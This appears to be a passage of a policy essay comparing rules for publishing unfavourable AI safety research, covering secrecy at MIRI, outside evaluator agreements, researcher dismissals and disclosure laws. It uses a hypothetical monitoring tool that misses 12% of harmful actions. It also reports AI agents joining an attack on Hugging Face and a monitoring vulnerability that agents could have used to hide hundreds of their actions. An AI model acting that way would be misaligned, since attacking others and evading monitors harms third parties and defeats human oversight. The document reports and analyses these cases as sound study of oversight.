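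1. MIRI tries to clear up confusion about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal.
2. Some of the resulting insights may be harmless. Interval arithmetic, for example, keeps track of errors in a calculation without making computers any faster.
3. Others may be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but helped people to develop machine learning, which can.
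4. Researchers can't tell in advance which kind they have found, and it may take years to become clear.
5. If they worry about this while they work, they will avoid whole areas of thought, perhaps including the ones they most need.
6. They should therefore think in private first and decide later what to release.

Soares also thought that outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas, and that explaining them would slow the research down. MIRI had tried closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared, and researchers reported they could think more freely. This was partly because they worried less about reputation. Soares wrote that people don't notice how much effort they spend on how their work will look to others until they try working in private. Secrecy can therefore reduce the influence of PR on what researchers think about, but it also makes an embarrassing result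 easy to hide.

MIRI expected that withholding its research would make it harder to recruit people, reduce feedback from outsiders, and make it harder to raise money from donors who couldn't see what they were paying for. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but expected faster research to outweigh them.

At the end of 2020 MIRI said that this research had made much less progress than it had hoped, and it moved its main efforts elsewhere. By 2022 its staff were publishing a lot, including Soares's critique of other people's plans. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the disappointing progress, since most ambitious research fails. But outsiders had no chance to point out a flaw early, and anyone who has similar ideas now will find it hard to learn why MIRI gave them up.

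A forum writer later argued that nearly all safety researchers should share their ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues, because far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe. Critics replied that it is very hard to think of an idea that would help AI developers much, since they already have plenty and mainly lack evidence about which ones work. A researcher too frightened to test an idea may also keep overestimating it. Another forum user suggested a milder rule, that researchers wait for someone else to publish ideas that developers are bound to discover anyway.

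MIRI's reasons apply much better to its own theoretical work than to the monitoring paper. The 12% figure is a finished result that takes one sentence to explain, and engineers could use it immediately. But if the company had adopted MIRI's rule, it would keep the figure private until someone made a case for releasing it.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

After two years of meetings with researchers, the Partnership drew up more detailed advice. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations to three groups:

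- **Researchers** should state what each paper contributes, why they did the work, what harm might follow and how much computing power they used. They should also make a habit of discussing possible harms with colleagues.
- **Research leaders** should review possible harms early, while it is still easy to change a project. They should also praise people who identify harms.
- **Conferences and journals** should ask peer reviewers whether the authors have thought seriously about possible harms. A separate panel should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

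The panel is separate partly because judging risk takes different expertise from judging a method. The Partnership also feared that authors would conceal risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. When the panel finds a sound paper risky, it should look for a way to publish some of it, perhaps by removing a passage or giving the code only to people it has vetted.

The AI conference NeurIPS required authors to describe the broader impact of their work in 2020 and introduced a checklist for 2021. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that such measures carry risks, including more work for overstretched reviewers and a false sense of security when they miss a danger. Expert panels also change their minds. An American board that advises on risky biology recommended removing parts of some bird flu research, then reversed its recommendation after seeing a revised manuscript.

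For the monitoring paper, the biggest problem is that a conference can't review something the company never submits. The Partnership also focused mainly on harm from new AI techniques, and much less on faults a company might want to hide. Its project page lists avoiding PR problems among the benefits of internal review. That benefit may persuade executives to set up a review, but they may then use it to block papers that would cause PR problems.

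The Partnership had tried out a review at a dinner it held with OpenAI in March 2019, soon after the GPT-2 announcement. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough, for instance in generating video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that a review probably couldn't stop similar work from appearing elsewhere, so panels should think about how long to delay publication and how to use that time.

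A short survey of 20 AI researchers followed. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, while others favoured review before publication or sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that organisations should follow common standards if the field restricted publication. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample "unscientific" and don't give the size of each group. The respondents were dinner guests, but even in a random sample of 20, seven choosing openness would have left the true share anywhere between about 18% and 57%. The survey therefore can't show which rule most researchers preferred then or prefer now.

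### Release a problem only with its solution

Unnamed people told Jasmine Sun that OpenAI won't release research about a problem until it has a solution. OpenAI hasn't published such a rule, and Jason Kwon's message to staff, quoted by eWeek, was less strict.

The rule has a reasonable defence. A company that must fix what it finds can't treat publishing a paper as enough. Readers learn about the danger and the fix together, so they have less cause for alarm. And attackers learn about a flaw only after the company has fixed it.

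In the monitoring case, the rule works well if the engineers finish the repair in three months as planned. The company then publishes the paper at about the time it would have released the last details under a hazard exception. But if the repair fails, the company says nothing, so it will stay silent longest about the problems that are hardest to solve. Security researchers often set a deadline for this reason, as the DeepMind team did when it gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with the attack on ChatGPT.

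The company also most needs help with those problems. Suppose its engineers have a 10% chance each month of finding a way to repair the tool. They will need ten months on average, during which 120 harmful actions will go unnoticed. If the company publishes the problem and five outside teams start work, each with the same chance of success, the monthly chance that someone finds a repair rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The average wait falls to just over two months, and the number of unnoticed actions to about 26. Secrecy would then be better only if publication multiplied the number of unnoticed actions per month by almost five.

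The outside teams might do much worse than this if they can't run the tool themselves. But customers would benefit from a warning even if nobody solved the problem, because they could have people check the riskiest actions.

The rule works even less well for AI's social effects. Legislators, not OpenAI, can set a state's rules for data centres or redesign a country's unemployment insurance, and they would do it better with the company's figures on electricity use and its forecasts of job losses. If OpenAI waited to publish until it had its own solution, it would withhold information from the people best placed to find one.

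### Rules about procedure

None of these rules settles when the communications office should see a paper. The Partnership recommends separating judgements of merit from judgements of risk, and a company could separate merit from publicity in the same way. Scientists would decide in writing whether the monitoring paper was sound before communications staff read it. If they found it sound and the company still refused to publish, the company couldn't plausibly blame the method. By contrast, researchers at Google in 2020 had to consult public relations staff before they even began work on a sensitive topic.

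Scientists also know which results their employer would like, and may judge an unwelcome paper more harshly without being told to. One remedy is to have them approve the method before they see the result.

Communications staff could be allowed to change the wording but not the findings. It isn't always obvious which edits change a finding. Replacing "misses 12%" with "catches 88%" doesn't, but deleting the tool's name does, because customers would no longer know that the paper was about their product. A company could list the facts that no editor may remove, such as the product, the method, the number of trials, the result and the limitations. The Partnership on AI suggests that authors might also report any edits their employer made, but it doesn't say how anyone would enforce this.

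AI companies have accepted similar limits on their power over outsiders' work, including for university studies of GPT-2 and for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Neither arrangement covered research by the companies' own employees.

A company could also record why it refused each paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, with details such as the subfield and the authors' employer. Suppose a company's record shows that it refused 3 of 60 papers favourable to it and 12 of 40 unfavourable ones, or 5% against 30%. Hazard might explain some of the difference, because papers about faults are more useful to attackers. If it does, most of the 12 would be published after the company repaired the faults, and anyone with access to the record could check whether they were. If only the reviewers can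 read the record, they could give hazard as the reason for every refusal and nobody else could check.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also wants researchers to publish the results they expect before they begin, much as many psychologists already publish their hypotheses and methods. A company could go further and promise in January to publish its tool's miss rate in April, whatever it is. Customers would then know that a result existed and would have good reason to suspect bad news if nothing appeared. Drug trial registration works similarly. But a company could test its tool privately first and announce only the tests it expected to pass. The promise would also need an exception for hazardous details, such as the list of missed actions.

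Finally, the institute proposes giving authors extra pages for negative results (those that are insignificant or contradict the researchers' hypothesis). It suggests publishers could even require all the negative results that came before a positive one. This would help in the earlier example of a company that runs five tests on an unsafe system and publishes only a favourable one. With the same 20% error rate, all five tests would miss the danger only 1 time in 3,125, so five favourable results out of five are much better evidence than one that the company picked.

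However, a negative result can be favourable to the company. A researcher who tries to fool the monitoring tool and fails has a negative result, which the company will gladly publish. If a researcher expected to find a flaw and measured a 12% miss rate, the result is positive but unfavourable. A company that wants to prevent selective publication should therefore promise to publish unfavourable results, whatever the researchers expected.

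### The monitoring paper under each rule

The table assumes that the 12% figure is sound and that the repair takes three months.

| Rule | What the company releases | When | Who decides | Tried in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish unless dangerous | The 12% and the method, then the missed actions | Now, then after the repair | Researchers, with security staff able to delay details | Roughly, with GPT-2 |
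| Case-by-case weighing | Probably the whole paper | When reviewers reach it | Senior reviewers | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| Private by default | Nothing, unless someone argues for release | No set date | The organisation's leaders | Yes, at MIRI |
| Partnership on AI | The paper, perhaps with parts removed | When a conference accepts it | The company, then peer reviewers and a risk panel | In part, at NeurIPS |
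| Only with a solution | The paper and an account of the repair | After three months, or never if the repair fails | Executives | Reportedly, at OpenAI |
| Merit first, then wording | All the findings, perhaps reworded | After both reviews | Scientists on content, communications staff on wording | Adapted from peer review |
| Record each refusal | A dated reason, if the company refuses the paper | At the refusal | Whoever refuses it | Proposed for publishers |
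| Commit in advance | The miss rate, whatever it is | On the promised date | The company, before the test | Borrowed from medicine and psychology |
| Publish negative results | The 12% and the tests that found no flaw | With the paper | Authors and publishers | Borrowed from other sciences |

The rules have more in common than the debate between their authors suggests. None requires the company to reveal the list of missed actions while attackers could still use it, and none gives embarrassment as a reason to refuse a paper. After a successful repair, the company would probably release the 12% under any of the first five rules except MIRI's. The rules differ mainly on the three months before the repair and on what happens if the repair never works.

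### Which rules give the best cover

The solution rule would be the most convenient for a company that wants to protect its image, because it delays only bad news. If the tool had missed only 0.1% of harmful actions, the company could announce this the same day, but it would have to find a solution before announcing a 12% miss rate. Suppose a company completes 20 studies, ten favourable and ten revealing a problem, and solves four of the problems within a year. It will have published 14 studies, 71% of them favourable, when only 50% of all its studies were, even if every manager applied the rule honestly.

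Secrecy by default doesn't have this bias, as long as the organisation withholds its good results too. A company that claims to keep research private but announces every flattering result is easy to catch. Case-by-case weighing is harder to check, because reviewers can always say that an unwelcome paper was different from the ones they approved. An organisation can plausibly use a hazard exception to justify withholding an unwelcome paper for the first three months, but much less plausibly after the repair.

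A public promise to release a result is the hardest of the proposed rules to abuse, because the company commits before it knows whether it will want to withhold the result. The company still chooses the test, so customers should ask why it chose that one.

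## Can outsiders or the law take the decision out of a company's hands?

A company can drop a publication rule it adopted voluntarily, often without telling anyone, but outside testers and lawmakers can make that harder. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have let several outside groups examine their systems, and California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require some disclosures. The companies still have a good deal of control over unfavourable findings, mostly through the right to remove confidential material.

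### When a rival runs the tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that normally surround their models.

A rival has little reason to protect the tested company's image. It may even be tempted to make the results look worse, though less so when the tested company is about to publish results on it too. The two companies exchanged results before releasing them, which gave each a chance to correct mistakes and, in principle, to ask for softer wording.

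The exercise covered only models that customers could already use. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it left out o3-pro because its testing tools didn't work with that model. A rival testing this way would never find out that a company's internal monitoring tool misses 12% of harmful actions. Neither company was obliged to repeat the exercise, so either could decline next time if it disliked the results.

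### What evaluators may publish

Outsiders need a company's permission to look for internal faults, and the company usually sets conditions. OpenAI described some of its conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Evaluators who tested a released model on their own could publish without approval, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from tests before release. OpenAI also made the final decision about what went into its system cards.

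METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It said OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. Communications staff therefore had formal power over an outside safety evaluation, though METR's note doesn't show that anyone changed a finding to protect OpenAI's image.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had different terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. Its own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI agreed at the start that they could describe the scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

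Some of the redactions are visible. The private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. It cited intellectual property, which is plausible because competitors can learn from a model's raw reasoning. The public version kept the most embarrassing finding, that about 700 agents had joined an attack on another company.

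OpenAI's less visible influence may matter more. It commented on the draft, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They also say in a footnote that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI's reputation could therefore influence the report even if nobody at OpenAI asked for a particular change, because the investigators wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders.

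One reader commented on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could limit future access or stop providing free use of its models. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits. The reader's conclusion goes too far, since the report told the public a great deal about a serious failure. When the investigators noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. But the reader was right that METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

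### A 61-page report and a public summary

OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research closely resembles the monitoring case. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, one researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the system.

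OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The evaluators published their summary just over ten weeks after the pilot ended. If the patches work, the risk of publishing the details was by then a weaker reason to omit them.

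### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR stronger publication rights in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

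Under these terms, METR could publish the 12% figure even if Anthropic disliked it. Anthropic could probably remove details that would help an attacker, and METR could tell readers if it thought the cuts went too far. METR (2026) had already done a similar check when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, assessing how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the public reasons for the removals.

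Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information are still off limits. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, so Anthropic might be able to keep parts of an internal investigation from METR by having lawyers direct it. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons under a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

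### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreement with Apollo has the most direct rule against protecting the company's image. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

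But Apollo can't always publish what employees tell it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitoring tool missed 12% of harmful actions. Apollo could publish that figure only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. That is better than silence, but customers still wouldn't have the figure.

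OpenAI also chooses which employees the assessors can speak to freely. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

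The other agreements are even more limited. Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An OpenAI spokesperson said no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over what it examines. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism.

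| Arrangement | What outsiders can publish | What the company can remove | Can outsiders discuss the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | A detailed report | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined confidential information | Yes, and it can dispute them |
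| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions |

If a company breaks such an agreement, the evaluator's most practical remedy is probably to say so publicly or stop working with the company. An evaluator that leaks a trade secret could lose its access and be sued. These agreements therefore rely partly on the company's concern for its reputation, which might also make it want to hide a finding.

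### The three dismissals

Outside evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the private messaging app Signal. OpenAI said it hadn't approved this use of Signal, but that it also had other reasons for dismissing them. In the statement carried by Financial Express, it said it had found a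 serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he shared a safety proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him.

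Wang's case is even less clear. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A company can have good commercial reasons for guarding its model designs. None of the three has said that OpenAI dismissed them to stop an embarrassing paper, so it isn't proven that OpenAI was protecting its image. But they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. About six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement that gave METR much less access than Altman had promised.

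The dismissals may still make unfavourable findings harder to obtain. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. Employees who don't know which conversations OpenAI objected to may avoid talking to outsiders at all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors, which would be useful regardless of which side is right about the dismissals.

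### Google's late safety report

A public promise can fail even when nobody is trying to hide a bad result. In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model they released, including its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish its first safety document for the model until mid-April, and outside researchers complained that the document contained little detail.

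Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. But people used the model for about three weeks without a report. The promise set no deadline, didn't say whether experimental versions counted, and carried no penalty beyond criticism.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives such promises some legal force. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of those risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law exempts models that a company gives to others mainly for development or evaluation, so a company in Google's position might still argue about what "experimental" means.

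Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years.

Other information goes only to officials. The table separates the two kinds of duty.

| Law | Information for the public | Information for officials | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
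|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk framework and reports on new models | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

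The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They also agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. A company could therefore claim to comply while offering much less access than Anthropic gives METR.

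These laws might not make the company in the monitoring case publish its 12% figure. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If the flaw could lead to harm that serious, the company might have to mention it in a confidential summary for the state. The public would learn of the flaw only if it affected the risk assessment for a new model.

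However, SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them. If the company had told the public that its monitoring kept those risks under control, it might have to correct the claim or stop making it. A company that had said nothing would have more freedom to stay silent. The law wouldn't cover the five studies that OpenAI reportedly dropped, because energy use, job losses and differences between users aren't catastrophic risks under its definition.

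The maximum fine is also much larger in Europe than in California. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The European maximum is at least 3%. A large company could easily afford the Californian fine, though it would also have to defend itself publicly against the state's attorney general.

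Lawsuits offer another way to obtain internal findings. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the state can ask the court to order it to hand over documents that it would not otherwise have published, and some may become public as evidence.

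### What the law protects employees from

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

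The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who contacts a journalist or a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, warnings to managers might qualify for protection if they were serious enough, but a message to METR probably wouldn't qualify under this part of the law.

New York's general labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct to a supervisor or public body. European whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if officials fail to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. None of these laws gives employees a general right to publish a study that their company has refused to publish.

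### Registering tests before the results are known

In medicine, trial registers let outsiders identify unpublished studies without relying on employees to reveal them. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new clinical trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law required the organisers of many trials to register them and to post the main results on a public website, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

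Registering clinical trials may have reduced the number of misleadingly positive results. In a 2015 *PLOS ONE* study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers in the later period had to commit to a main outcome in advance, so they couldn't easily switch to a different one if the result was disappointing. But treatments and methods had also changed, so the drop in positive results may have had several causes.

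Many researchers still disobey the rules. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results by the legal deadline, and 64% had by the time of the study. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but American regulators didn't send their first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-government organisations, so commercial interests don't necessarily lead to worse reporting.

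Even weak compliance would let outsiders see which results are missing, which they can't do in AI now. If a company registered 50 safety tests and reported 32 of them (64%), anyone could ask about each of the other 18. Some gaps would have innocent explanations, such as a late report, but suspicion would at least fall on the company that hadn't reported.

A register for AI tests could list the model, the behaviour to be measured, the number of trials, the main result to be reported and the deadline. In an entry for the monitoring tool, the company might state that it will plant 5,000 harmful actions and publish the miss rate by June. Evaluators could register their work too, and agree with the company in advance that it can't redact the main result. METR's Hugging Face investigation already had something similar. It had seven set questions, and readers could check whether the report answered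 them.

Some parts of the medical system would need to change for AI. A drug trial takes months and needs patients, while a company can repeat many AI tests overnight, so it could much more easily rehearse a test in private before registering it. An outside evaluator could make this harder by choosing the planted actions and keeping them secret until the test. Publishing the full test in advance would also let developers train their models to pass it, so the evaluator could file the details with a regulator and publish only the main question and deadline.

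Registering every quick experiment would also take much of researchers' time. Companies could reasonably start by registering tests of the safeguards they describe to customers or rely on in their published safety frameworks. AI companies can publish their results without a journal, so a law would have to require registration, or large customers would have to insist on it before buying.

A register could also cover subjects that the disclosure laws leave out. If OpenAI's researchers had registered their studies when they began them, outsiders would know whether the company had dropped a study of rural and urban ChatGPT use or had never started one.
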